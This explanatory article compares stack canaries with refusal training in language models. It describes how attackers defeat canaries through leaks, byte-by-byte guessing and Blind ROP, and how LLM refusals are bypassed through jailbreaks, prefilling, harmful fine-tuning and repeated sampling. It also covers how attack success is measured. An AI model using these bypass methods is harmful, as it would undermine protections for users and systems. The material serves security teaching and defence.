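# Cheap default protections and how attackers get around them, from stack canaries to refusal training

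## What a cheap default protection is

A cheap default protection is a safeguard that developers switch on for everyone because it requires few resources and no redesign of the system it protects. The standard example in software is the stack canary, a secret value placed next to a sensitive spot in a program's memory, which the program checks for changes. The closest counterpart in artificial intelligence is refusal training, which teaches a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests. Attackers found ways around both, and developers then added further protections. Understanding this history requires knowing what happens in memory when a program calls a function and how a chat model writes an answer.

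### A function call in C

Much operating-system and network software is written in C, and C programs consist of functions that call one another. When one function calls another, the processor stores a return address on the call stack, a region of memory that grows with every call and shrinks with every return. The return address is the location where the processor resumes when the called function finishes. The called function stores its own variables on the stack beside this address. One of them may be a buffer, a block of fixed size that holds, for example, a user name arriving over the network.

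C does not check whether the name fits. Suppose the buffer has room for 16 bytes and the function copies in the whole name, however long it is. On a typical 64-bit machine with no protection, the next 8 bytes might hold bookkeeping for the calling function, and the 8 bytes after those the return address. The stack grows toward lower addresses while copying runs toward higher ones, so a name that is too long spills toward the return address. A 32-byte name fills the buffer with its first 16 bytes, overwrites the bookkeeping with the next 8 and replaces the return address with the last 8.

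The overflow has no visible effect until the function ends, when the processor fetches the address and jumps to it. An accidental overflow usually leaves garbage in that slot, and the program crashes. An attacker can instead set the last 8 bytes to the address where they want the program to go next.

This is a stack buffer overflow. An attacker can use it to make the processor jump to useful instructions somewhere in memory. Those instructions can come from the input, because the same memory holds data and code, or from code the program already contains. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) traces such flaws to a failure to separate data that users may change from data the program needs for its own operation.

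### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. For an answer of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ to a request x, the probability is

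P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

Every factor after the first depends on the answer so far as well as on the request. The opening words of an answer are therefore input for the rest, whether the software or someone else wrote them. Because the software draws each token at random, the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

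The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units of its network influence one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training adjusts the same weights toward the behavior the developer wants. Refusal comes from this second stage. It isn't stored separately from the rest of what the model has learned, and anyone who can change the weights can change it.

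The request x also contains the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write for the model. Williams-King and colleagues point out that the user's text follows these instructions in one string, with no strict boundary between the two.

### Three marks of a cheap default

The first defining feature is that developers can add the protection without redesigning anything. A compiler, the tool that turns C source code into machine instructions, inserts canaries automatically, so the programmer only has to recompile the program, without changing its source. Refusal training likewise starts with a pre-trained model and keeps its architecture. Williams-King and colleagues call this retrofitting and expect it to leave gaps. The alternative is a structural fix, a redesign that removes a whole class of flaw. For example, programmers can rewrite a C program in a language that checks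 every array access.

A cheap default protection also blocks one step that known attacks have in common. Overflows differ in the bug they exploit and the attacker's goal, but the classic ones all write straight through the memory between the buffer and the return address, and all depend on the function returning. The canary sits in that memory, and the program checks it just before the return. Harmful requests differ even more widely, but the model has to begin complying before it can help with any of them, and refusal training targets that first step. This makes the protection cheap because nobody has to find each bug or list each dangerous fact. However, the bug stays in the program, and the model can keep whatever it learned in pre-training.

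Last, the protection rests on an assumption that an attacker may be able to falsify. A canary works as long as the attacker does not know its value, so an information leak, meaning any behavior that lets an attacker learn a value the defense needs to keep secret, undoes it. Refusal training leans on several assumptions at once:

- Requests resemble the ones on which the model learned to refuse. A jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse, falsifies this. Williams-King and colleagues note that a model can act on far more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.
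- The model produces the first words of its own answer. Prefilling, which fixes those words in advance, falsifies this.
- The weights stay as the developer left them. Harmful fine-tuning, further training that removes refusals on purpose or as a side effect, falsifies this.

Every protection assumes something. A bank's encryption, for example, assumes that nobody else holds the key. The third mark is about how hard it is to make the assumption false, which depends heavily on what the attacker can access.

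### What the attacker can reach

At the lowest level of access, an attacker sends inputs and reads outputs. A user in a chat window controls one message at a time, but a customer who connects through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which other software calls the model, can often control more of the input. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the input that an attack can manipulate: the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation (including invented assistant replies), the user's message, the definitions and results of tools, and follow-up messages.

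At the next level of access, the provider offers features beyond plain text exchange. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) calls this "gray-box" access and examines three such features: fine-tuning on the customer's own examples, function calling (which lets the model trigger outside programs), and retrieval from customer-supplied documents. Some APIs also return the model's probabilities for candidate tokens, which an attacker can use to judge how close a failed attempt came. The provider still runs the model and can withdraw any of these features.

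At the top level, the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can reach this level with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the attacker can then run the model locally, change any component or parameter, and fine-tune it. No provider can monitor the traffic or close the attacker's account.

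The usual color names for these levels are unreliable, so it is safer to ask what the attacker can do. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of one open-weight model, "white-box" attackers control how the software draws tokens but cannot change the weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies access to token probabilities as black-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators and not attackers, classifies it as grey-box.

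Knowledge of the defense is separate from access. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. For example, an attacker who knows about a stack canary looks for a way to leak its value instead of sending longer and longer inputs. Nasr and colleagues require an adaptive attacker to modify their strategy to counter the defense's design and to have considerable resources to carry it out. Replaying a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts doesn't meet this standard, and neither does running a general-purpose search program that isn't tailored to the defense, even if the program learns from the model's replies.

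Computer security ordinarily assumes such a well-informed opponent, one who knows the design and has ample computing power. A defense can still hold under that assumption if breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. Nasr and colleagues count a defense as too weak if it can be broken with a fixed amount of computing on ordinary hardware, such as a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours.

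### Attack success rate

Most measurements of refusal training report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated number of tries and a stated judge. The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the rate counts the attacker's goals, not individual attacks. If the rule allows 100 tries, a request counts as a success even if 99 tries fail and only one works.

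If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% for 90 tries, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), and 98% for 392 tries, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. They chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had drawn that many responses per request when testing their own method on a Llama 2 model. Huang and colleagues counted the best of the 392 and reported 89% success, compared with 31% for a rival method. The rival got only one response per request, so the two percentages don't show which attack is stronger.

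The formula is only a guide, since a good attacker learns from failures and real requests differ in difficulty. For example, suppose 100 requests have an average single-try success rate of 20%. If 20 of them always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries. If each one succeeds a fifth of the time, nearly all will succeed within 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 models. As they raised the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, the single-try rate held at around 20% until the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed.

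Repeating a harmful request can get past a model's refusals even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded when tried once, but half did when each was tried 100 times at a default temperature, according to another language model acting as judge. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. The model is old and small, and the judge had not been independently validated in this setting, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The results do show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

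How answers are judged can change the measured success rate as much as the number of tries. Some studies search the answer for refusal phrases and count it as harmful if they find none. By that rule, Nguyen and colleagues scored 144 of 150 requests translated into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, as successful. When a language model graded the answers for specific and convincing content, 4 of the 150 passed. The researchers read the 50 answers from one of the three models and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English, which partly explains the difference.

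Better judges err too, and their errors need not fall evenly. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of failures that it miscounts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate can still be 46% for one system and 60% for the other, if the judge makes more false negatives on the first and more false positives on the second.

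### Defense in depth and false assurance

A cheap default that attackers can get around may still be worth having, depending on what other protections accompany it. Defense in depth means arranging several protections so that defeating one does not defeat the rest. Timm and colleagues compare it to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine. For AI, this usually means considering the system around the model as well as the model itself. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system. A system can include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs whatever the model does.

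A second layer of protection helps only if it stops attacks that the first layer misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% still do when the same disguise fools both. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first already has, and an adaptive attacker tries to raise that second probability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, therefore distinguishes defense in depth from duplication and calls for safeguards that draw on partly independent observations, models and authority.

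False assurance is more confidence in a protection than its performance against a determined attacker warrants. A weak protection does not automatically create it. For example, a canary misleads nobody if everyone regards it as only a nuisance to attackers. False assurance becomes a problem when someone releases a product, grants it wider permissions or drops another safeguard because the protection passed a test. Timm and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organization FAR.AI, say that failing their minimum standard for AI safeguards shows that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but meeting it does not guarantee that the model is secure. A product with several layers of protection can also give its owners false assurance if nobody has tested whether one trick gets past all of them.

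## Stack canaries and the leaks that defeated them

Stack canaries became popular through *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998), which changed fewer than 100 lines of the C compiler GCC to make it add a canary to every function. The paper took the name from the birds that Welsh miners carried underground to warn of bad air. Alexander Snarskii had already written a similar check for the operating system FreeBSD, but it covered only functions in the system's C library, while StackGuard could protect any program recompiled with it.

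### How the check works

When it starts, a program compiled with StackGuard fills a table with random values, and each function uses one fixed entry. When a function is called, the processor stores the return address on the stack. The function then copies its random value, called a canary, from the table to the spot beside that address. Just before returning, it compares the copy with the original. If they match, it removes the canary and returns normally.

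If they differ, the function jumps to a handler that ends the process. Cowan and colleagues didn't try to repair the damage, because by then the overflow has corrupted an unknown amount of other memory. The exit routine uses only fixed code and data, so it doesn't depend on anything the attacker may have changed. If the program is a network service, another program then has to restart it.

In the earlier example, a 32-byte name was enough to replace the return address behind a 16-byte buffer. With an 8-byte canary between the buffer and the bookkeeping, the name must be 40 bytes long, and bytes 17 to 24 overwrite the canary. If those eight bytes are wrong, the program halts before it uses the forged address. StackGuard's first version ran on 32-bit processors and put a 4-byte canary directly next to the return address, which left the bookkeeping exposed. A later version moved the canary to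 protect both.

The scheme works only if nobody can change the return address without also changing the canary. Cowan and colleagues acknowledged that this is not always true, since a stray pointer can alter any word in memory. But an ordinary buffer overflow writes bytes in sequence, so it has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address.

### Terminator, random and XOR canaries

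A canary's contents determine which overflows it can catch. *StackGuard: Simple Stack Smash Protection for GCC* (Wagle and Cowan, 2003) compares three designs.

A terminator canary is a publicly known value made of characters at which C's text-handling functions stop, such as the zero byte that ends a string and the line feed that ends a line. An attacker who overflows a buffer through one of these functions can't write the whole canary and go on to reach the return address, because the copying stops at the terminator. But functions that copy a given number of bytes don't stop at terminators, so an attacker can use them to overwrite the canary with its own value and continue. An attacker who can overflow the same buffer repeatedly can also replace the return address first and restore the canary with later writes.

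A random canary is a secret number that changes each time the program starts. It works against any kind of sequential copying, but the program has to keep the secret in memory for the comparison, and a bug may reveal it.

An XOR canary combines the secret, r, with the return address, a. The program stores r XOR a on the stack, a number with a 1 wherever the bits of r and a differ. Before returning, it computes the XOR of r and the return address now on the stack, and halts if the result differs from the stored canary. This catches an attacker who gains control of a pointer and uses it to overwrite the return address directly, leaving the canary alone. The other designs miss that attack, but a leaked secret defeats an XOR canary as well.

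By 2003, implementations used different kinds of canary. Wagle and Cowan chose terminator canaries for the third version of StackGuard because nearly all stack overflows came from string operations. ProPolice, Hiroaki Etoh's reworking of the idea for GCC, used random canaries. Microsoft's C++ compiler combined the secret with the return address, as StackGuard had done for a while in 1999.

### The 1998 tests

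To test StackGuard, Cowan and colleagues collected working exploits for eight vulnerable programs. They ran each exploit against the ordinary program and then against a version recompiled with canaries. They also tested MemGuard, an alternative that makes the return address read-only while the function runs.

Without protection, seven of the attacks gave the attacker a shell (a command line) with full administrator rights, and the eighth gave one with the web server's rights. With canaries, all eight failed. The bugs in two of the programs, the file server Samba and the web counter wwwcount, became public only after StackGuard existed. This is good evidence that a low-overhead default protection can stop attacks on bugs nobody has found yet, which is its main advantage.

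Two of the eight results were partly luck, because the attacks didn't depend on changing a return address. The exploit for SuperProbe overwrote a function pointer, a variable holding the address of code to run, and the exploit for Perl overwrote data outside the stack. Both failed because adding canaries had shifted other things in memory. When the researchers adjusted the attacks to the new layout, both produced an administrator shell. MemGuard stopped the SuperProbe attack, because the overflow hit a protected return address on its way to the pointer, but it had no effect on the Perl attack.

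The remaining six results are more reliable, but those exploits were written to attack ordinary programs and included nothing to get around a canary. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that no attacks designed to overcome StackGuard had been found so far. They also wanted a larger sample, but security organizations were reluctant to release exploits and old vulnerable source code was hard to find.

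In another test, recompiling the program umount with canaries didn't stop the attack, because the flaw was in the C library it used. The attack failed only after the researchers recompiled the library as well.

To measure the worst-case slowdown, Cowan and colleagues timed a program that only increased a counter 500 million times. Canaries added 125% to the time needed to call the simplest function and 69% to 80% for two slightly larger ones. The canary takes seven instructions however much work the function does, so the percentage falls as functions grow. Among real programs, a tool that indexes source code took 80% longer on a small set of files and 42% longer on a large one, while GCC took 7% longer.

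MemGuard slowed programs far more. GCC took more than three times as long to run with a version that protected only the four most recent function calls, and about 50 times as long with the full version. Wagle and Cowan reported that later tests of canaries on the Apache web server and the remote-login program OpenSSH found an overhead too small to distinguish from measurement noise. These are the developers' own figures, but OpenBSD's developers also described the overhead of ProPolice as negligible.

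### The argument on Bugtraq

On December 18, 1997, a month before the StackGuard paper appeared at a conference, Cowan (1997) announced the tool on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, in *StackGuard: Automatic Protection From Stack-smashing Attacks*. The next day, Tim Newsham (1997) replied in *Re: StackGuard* that it protected only the return address and left many programs open to overflow attacks.

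In one of Newsham's examples, a program temporarily takes on administrator rights and stores the user's real identity in a variable next to a buffer. An overflow that changes this variable lets the user keep extra rights when the program tries to give them up. In another example, the overflow changes both a pointer and the value that the program is about to write through it, so the attacker can alter any four bytes in memory. Steve Bellovin (1997), in *Re: StackGuard*, added that the first such security flaw he knew of was in an early version of Unix, where an input buffer sat next to the flag recording whether a user had logged in. An attacker could change that flag without touching a return address, which Cowan agreed was all that StackGuard protected.

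Newsham also described how a program could leak its canary. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, and code that prints a string keeps reading until it finds one. Suppose an attacker supplies a file name that fills its buffer right up to the canary, with no zero byte in between. If the program can't open the file and prints the name in an error message, it prints the canary as well. The attacker can then send a second overflow that contains the correct canary.

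Cowan answered that this required a second flaw in the program, and that each function had its own canary, so a leak in one function would not help against another. Newsham replied that the canaries all came from one predictable calculation, so knowing one might be enough to work out the rest. He also suggested that an attacker might overwrite the table of canaries with a single value of their choosing.

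Cowan accepted both points. StackGuard was using an ordinary random-number generator seeded with the time of day, and he made no claims about its cryptographic strength. He also proposed making the table read-only, which StackGuard later did. When Etoh claimed in 2000 to have found a way past the XOR version, Cowan (2000) replied in *Re: stackguard 1.21 vulnerability* that the attack would fail because the table was write-protected.

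Cowan still disputed that a random 32-bit canary was easy to guess, since the attacker had to send every guess to the victim's machine. A wrong guess would end the program, which would have new canaries when it restarted. This is a good argument for programs that restart from scratch, but later attacks would show that many servers don't.

Behind their technical points, Newsham and Cowan disagreed about whether to build such a tool at all. Newsham wanted vendors to review their code aggressively so that "we wouldn't have the need for interim hacks," though he granted that such tools reduced the number of attacks and bought time. Cowan agreed that code without overflows would be better, but he expected operating-system vendors to keep shipping buggy code for a long time. They largely agreed about what a canary could do, but Cowan was more realistic about vendors. Five years later, he and Wagle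 still described buffer overflows as the leading cause of software vulnerability.

### Getting past a canary without guessing it

Several of the weaknesses that Newsham and Cowan discussed led to changes in how compilers arrange memory. ProPolice places buffers next to the canary and other variables on the far side of the buffers, so an overflow toward the canary no longer overwrites those variables. GCC's version, the Stack Smashing Protector, also copies a function's arguments. This would defeat some of Newsham's examples, but one buffer can still overflow into another. A stack canary doesn't protect data outside the stack, such as the data in the Perl attack.

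Cowan and colleagues also foresaw that an attacker might write past the canary without changing it. Some arrays contain small unused gaps, and a copy that skips these gaps could leave a canary inside one of them untouched. They expected this to be rare and hard to exploit.

A different bug later produced the same effect in yaSSL, a library that the MySQL database used for encrypted connections. To decide where in a buffer to start writing, yaSSL subtracted a length supplied by the other side of the connection from the size of the buffer. An attacker who supplied too large a length could move the starting point outside the buffer and overwrite a return address without touching the canary, so a longer or more random canary would not have helped. The attack worked only with short inputs, because a longer one would have overwritten the canary too.

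A leak, by contrast, leaves the canary in place but makes it useless. Any bug that shows an attacker the right part of memory, such as Newsham's error message, can provide the leak. Cowan correctly replied that this requires a second flaw, which makes attacks harder. But on some servers, an attacker can produce the leak using only the overflow and the canary itself.

### Guessing one byte at a time

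Many servers handle requests with a set of worker processes. On Unix-like systems, a parent process creates each worker with fork, which copies the parent's memory, including the canary. If a worker crashes, the parent forks a new one with the same canary.

The attacker can use this to guess the canary one byte at a time. They send an input that fills the buffer and overwrites only the first byte of the canary. The other seven bytes are unchanged, so if the guess is right, the check passes and the server carries on as normal. If it is wrong, the worker crashes and the connection closes without an answer. Once the attacker has found the first byte, they include it in the next input and start on the second.

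An attacker who has to guess all eight bytes of the canary at once faces 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. An attacker who can confirm each byte separately needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. If every value of a byte is equally likely, finding the right one takes (1 + 256) / 2 = 128.5 tries on average, or 1,028 for all eight bytes.

Petsios, Kemerlis and colleagues (2015) correctly give 2,048 as the maximum in *DynaGuard*, but call it the average in their slides for the same conference.

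On Linux the first byte of the canary is always zero, which leaves seven bytes to guess on a 64-bit system. *Preventing brute force attacks against stack canary protection on networking servers* (Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll, 2013) covers the 32-bit case, where three of the four bytes are random. The averages below hold if the canary stays the same and the attacker never repeats a guess.

| Canary | All at once, maximum | All at once, average | Byte by byte, maximum | Byte by byte, average |
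|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random bytes | 2⁶⁴ | about 2⁶³ | 2,048 | 1,028 |
| 8 bytes, one fixed at zero | 2⁵⁶ | about 2⁵⁵ | 1,792 | about 900 |
| 4 bytes, one fixed at zero | 2²⁴ | about 2²³ | 768 | about 386 |

The zero byte makes guessing slightly easier, but it also works like a small terminator canary. A function that copies strings can't write the zero and then continue to the next byte, so an attacker can't use such a function for byte-by-byte guessing. The attack needs an overflow that can write any value and stop exactly where the attacker wants.

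### From Hawkes to Blind ROP

Petsios and colleagues trace the technique to Ben Hawkes's 2006 talk on OpenBSD at the Ruxcon conference. Adam Zabrocki discussed it again in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 2010, covering Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD. In 2013 Nikolaos Rangos, who used the name Kingcope, released an exploit for the popular web server Nginx that built on this work. The way Unix creates processes had left the attack possible throughout those seven years.

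*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) then presented Blind ROP, an attack that requires neither the server's source code nor a copy of the program. ROP, or return-oriented programming, reuses code by chaining together instructions already in the program. The attacker has to know an input that overflows a buffer on the stack, and the server has to restart after each crash. At first, the attacker learns little from each request beyond whether the server crashed.

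The attacker first guesses the canary byte by byte, then guesses the bookkeeping data and return address stored after it in the same way. The return address reveals where the program's code sits in memory, which defeats ASLR, the practice of loading code at unpredictable addresses. The attacker then finds useful pieces of code by trying addresses and watching whether the server crashes, hangs or keeps running. Once they have enough pieces to make the server send out its own memory, they can download the program and finish the attack by standard methods.

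The researchers automated all this in a tool called Braille, which obtained a shell on all three targets they tried. The first was a small server that stood in for a company's private software. A colleague had written it, and the researchers hadn't seen its code. The second was an older version of MySQL with the yaSSL flaw. The third was Nginx with its 2013 flaw, compiled by hand so that it wouldn't match any standard copy.

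| Target | Requests to read the stack | Requests in total | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's private server | 1,028 | 1,950 | 5 |
| MySQL with yaSSL | 406 | 3,851 | 20 |
| Nginx | 846 | 2,401 | 1 |

The 1,028 requests for the private server match the average calculated above only by coincidence. They cover the bookkeeping and the return address as well as the canary, and some address bytes are predictable enough to skip. The MySQL figure includes no canary guesses because the yaSSL bug bypasses the canary. The attack needed this bypass because MySQL restarts completely after a crash and gets a new canary, as Cowan had described in 1997. The restarts also took time, which made this attack the slowest.

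Blind ROP has limits. Bittau and colleagues applied it only to simple stack overflows on 64-bit Linux. If a load balancer sends successive requests to different machines, what the attacker learned from one may be wrong for the next. Windows has no equivalent of fork, so a process there gets a new canary after a crash. The attack also leaves evidence. Nginx, for example, logs every crash, although an attack that takes a minute may be over before anyone reads the log.

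### Giving each process its own canary

Bittau and colleagues recommend restarting a crashed worker from scratch so that it draws a new canary, but this gives up the quick copying that makes forking servers convenient. Another proposal, from one set of Linux security patches, is to wait 30 seconds before replacing a crashed worker. At that rate, the average 900 guesses for a 64-bit Linux canary would take seven and a half hours. An administrator might notice the attack on a busy site but miss it overnight on a small one. The delay also gives attackers an easy way to keep a server out of action.

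Changing the canary without a full restart is hard because a new worker inherits its parent's unfinished function calls, whose canaries are already on the stack. If the worker changes the master value and later returns from one of these calls, the old canary won't match and the worker will halt even though nobody has attacked it.

Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll noticed that in most network servers this never happens, because a worker handles its requests and exits without returning to the functions it inherited. Their method, RenewSSP, therefore changes only the master value, right after the fork. Administrators can add it by loading a small library when the server starts, without recompiling anything. The researchers tested it on several web servers and a complete Linux distribution, and describe the overhead as almost negligible.

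They also explain why earlier developers thought the idea wasn't worthwhile. Against an attacker who guesses the whole canary at once, changing the value after each crash only doubles the average number of tries, because the attacker can no longer rule out failed values. The change helps much more against byte-by-byte guessing. Finding the first byte of one worker's canary doesn't help the attacker guess the next worker's, so the attacker has to guess all the bytes at once.

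DynaGuard handles the workers that do return to inherited functions. It records where every canary sits on the stack, and after a fork it replaces them all, along with the master value. Petsios and colleagues built it as an add-on for GCC and confirmed that it stopped public exploits against Nginx. It slowed programs by 1.2% on average and 5.4% at worst, and slowed web and database servers by less than 0.5% on average. They also made a version for programs whose source code isn't available, but it relies on a tool that rewrites the program as it runs, and the total slowdown averaged about 170%.

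Both repairs add little overhead, which was also part of StackGuard's appeal, but adoption was slow. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll expected their technique to become standard on desktops and servers. Two years later, Petsios and colleagues, who developed DynaGuard, wrote that the problem, known since 2006, remained unaddressed. They blamed the variety of programs and operating systems that use canaries, which makes any change hard to test for compatibility. *DiffGuard* (2018) offered another defense. StackGuard had spread partly because existing programs and libraries kept working as before, and a repair has to meet the same condition across many more systems.

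### Why compilers keep them

Canaries still stop an attacker who has one sequential overflow, no leak and no way to keep guessing at the same canary. Against a 64-bit Linux program that restarts with a new canary each time, each guess has about a 1 in 72 million billion chance of succeeding. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll note that canaries and the other standard protections are sometimes the only barrier until someone installs a patch.

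In such a case, the canary turns a takeover into a crash. Cowan and colleagues thought this meant that developers could wait until their next regular release to fix overflows and administrators could stop rushing to install patches. This was poor advice for forking servers, because an attacker guessing the canary byte by byte uses crashes to identify wrong guesses. Canaries are more useful for limiting the harm from unknown bugs than as a reason to leave known ones unfixed. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll-Ripoll (2019) argue in *SSPFA* that canaries fail to protect Android and create a false sense of security.

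Compiler developers kept canaries despite these attacks. Microsoft shipped its own version as a standard part of its C++ compiler before GCC had one. OpenBSD has used ProPolice by default since December 2002, according to slides from the project. GCC later adopted ProPolice, at first as an option users had to switch on, and by 2015 the LLVM compiler also supported canaries.

This is partly because the alternatives were slow or broke existing code. Checking every access to a buffer would prevent overflows, and Wagle and Cowan called it the ultimate way to eliminate them. But one such system for GCC made programs 10 to 30 times slower. Another made them only about five times slower, but it changed the format of pointers, which broke compatibility with existing code. Compilers had improved by 2014, but Bittau and colleagues said these checks could still make programs take up to twice as long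 to run, and developers used them mostly for testing.

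## What software security added after stack canaries

Because bounds checks were too slow for everyday use, developers of compilers, operating systems and processors added other protections around the canary. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of these attacks and defenses, divides the takeover of a program into steps. First, a pointer (a variable holding a memory address) comes to point past the end of its buffer or to memory the program has already freed. The program then writes through that pointer and overwrites a stored code address. The attacker has to know which address to put there, the program has to jump to it, and the instructions at that address have to run.

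A canary interferes with these steps only when the attacker overwrites a return address. Szekeres and colleagues therefore rank it and a similar check in Windows as the weakest of the protections then in wide use. Later protections dealt with other steps.

### Non-executable memory and code reuse

At first, attackers could put machine code in their input and point the forged return address at it, because the processor ran whatever bytes the address pointed to. Processor makers then added permissions for each page, a small, fixed-size block of memory. The operating system marks data pages as non-executable and code pages as read-only, so no page is both writable and executable. Microsoft calls its version Data Execution Prevention.

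The processor does the checking, so the slowdown is negligible. Browsers are an exception to the rule because they compile JavaScript into machine code while a web page is open, and the new code is briefly in memory that the browser can still write to.

Attackers responded with code reuse, which needs no new instructions. In the simplest form of code reuse, the forged return address points to a complete function in the C library. In 2007, Hovav Shacham described ROP, the more flexible form that Blind ROP uses. The attacker first searches the program for gadgets, short sequences of instructions that end in a return. One gadget might load a number from the stack, and another might add two numbers.

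The overflow then writes a list of gadget addresses onto the stack, starting where the function's return address was. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the first gadget. Each gadget ends with a return instruction that sends the processor to the next address in the list. Numbers placed between the addresses serve as the gadgets' data.

According to Szekeres and colleagues, large libraries such as the C library usually contain enough gadgets for any computation, and tools can chain them together automatically. Some researchers tried to remove useful gadgets from programs, but attackers could still reuse whole functions. No rule can stop the reused code from running, because the processor has to be able to run the program's own code. Defenders therefore tried to hide the code's location and limit where the program could jump.

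### Hiding the addresses

ASLR places the stack, the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs), the libraries and sometimes the main program at random addresses. An attacker who can overwrite a return address then doesn't know which address to write there.

In 2013 this protection had several gaps. Most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed address, because making it movable slowed programs by 10% on average. 32-bit machines had so few possible positions that attackers could try them all. Attackers could also fill memory with copies of their code so that a random jump was likely to hit one. Or they could change only the lowest byte of a stored address, which redirects the jump to somewhere nearby, without needing to know the rest of the address.

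Leaks were a more serious problem because they work no matter how many positions there are. Szekeres and colleagues explain that an attacker can turn any memory error into a leak. For example, an overflow can change the stored length of a JavaScript string, which lets a script on the attacker's web page read past the string's end. The script finds an address there and uses it to build the ROP chain on the victim's machine.

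The survey lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against software including Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. All six bypassed both non-executable memory and ASLR by using an information leak followed by ROP. None had to bypass a canary, because they took control through function pointers and similar data instead of return addresses. The six are examples selected for illustration, so they don't show how often such attacks succeeded.

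### How the odds combine

Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, calculate how much protection a canary and ASLR give together. Suppose the canary has n random bits, the attacker can name 2ᵐ addresses, and V of those lead somewhere useful. An overflow that replaces both the canary and the return address succeeds on a single guess with a probability of at most

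(1 / 2ⁿ) × (V / 2ᵐ).

Suppose the canary has 1,000 possible values and one address in 100 is useful to the attacker. A guess gets past the canary alone 1 time in 1,000, past ASLR alone 1 time in 100, and past both 1 time in 100,000. The probabilities multiply because the two secrets are independent and the attacker must guess both at once.

Combining two protections doesn't always multiply the attacker's difficulty. PointGuard, by Cowan and others, encrypts a program's pointers in memory. Adding it to ASLR gains nothing in this model, because with either protection the attacker has to supply a value that the program turns into a valid address. Ochoa and colleagues compare the combinations on a 64-bit machine for an attacker who makes about 34 million guesses. The chance of success is at most about 1 in 8 million with ASLR and PointGuard, the same as with either alone, but about 1 in 10²⁶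 with ASLR and a canary. These figures overstate the protection because they assume that all 64 bits are random. The researchers also say that this many guesses would take over nine days at one per millisecond, but the correct figure is about nine hours.

The gain also disappears if the attacker can test one secret at a time. On a server that keeps the same secrets after a crash, an attacker can overwrite the canary without touching the return address, as in Blind ROP. In the small example, finding the canary takes at most 1,000 tries and finding a useful address then takes about 100 more, for a total of about 1,100 instead of 100,000.

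If a leak reveals λ bits of the canary, the first factor rises from 1/2^n to 1/2^(n−λ). Leaking the whole canary removes the need to guess it, which in the example improves the attacker's odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

The canary and the return address sit close together on the stack, so a bug that reveals one stretch of memory can reveal both. ASLR moves code in large blocks, so an attacker who knows the return address can calculate the address of every gadget in the same block. The attacker no longer has to guess either secret, and the attack can succeed on the first try however long the secrets are.

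Ochoa and colleagues propose a design that would work even if an attacker knew every canary value. The server runs two copies of the program with different canaries, sends every input to both, and stops if the outputs differ. An overflow can write only one value in the canary's position, so it crashes at least one copy. The design requires running everything twice, and the researchers concede that an attack on one copy might disable the check on the other.

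### Restricting where a program may jump

Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed control-flow integrity (CFI) in 2005. A tool works out in advance which targets each computed jump may have, and the program checks the target before jumping. An attacker who overwrites a function pointer can then only send the program to one of the allowed targets. Unlike stack canaries, CFI doesn't have to rely on a secret.

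These lists have to include every target the program might legitimately use, and Göktas and colleagues showed in 2014 that code reuse can still work within the permitted jumps.

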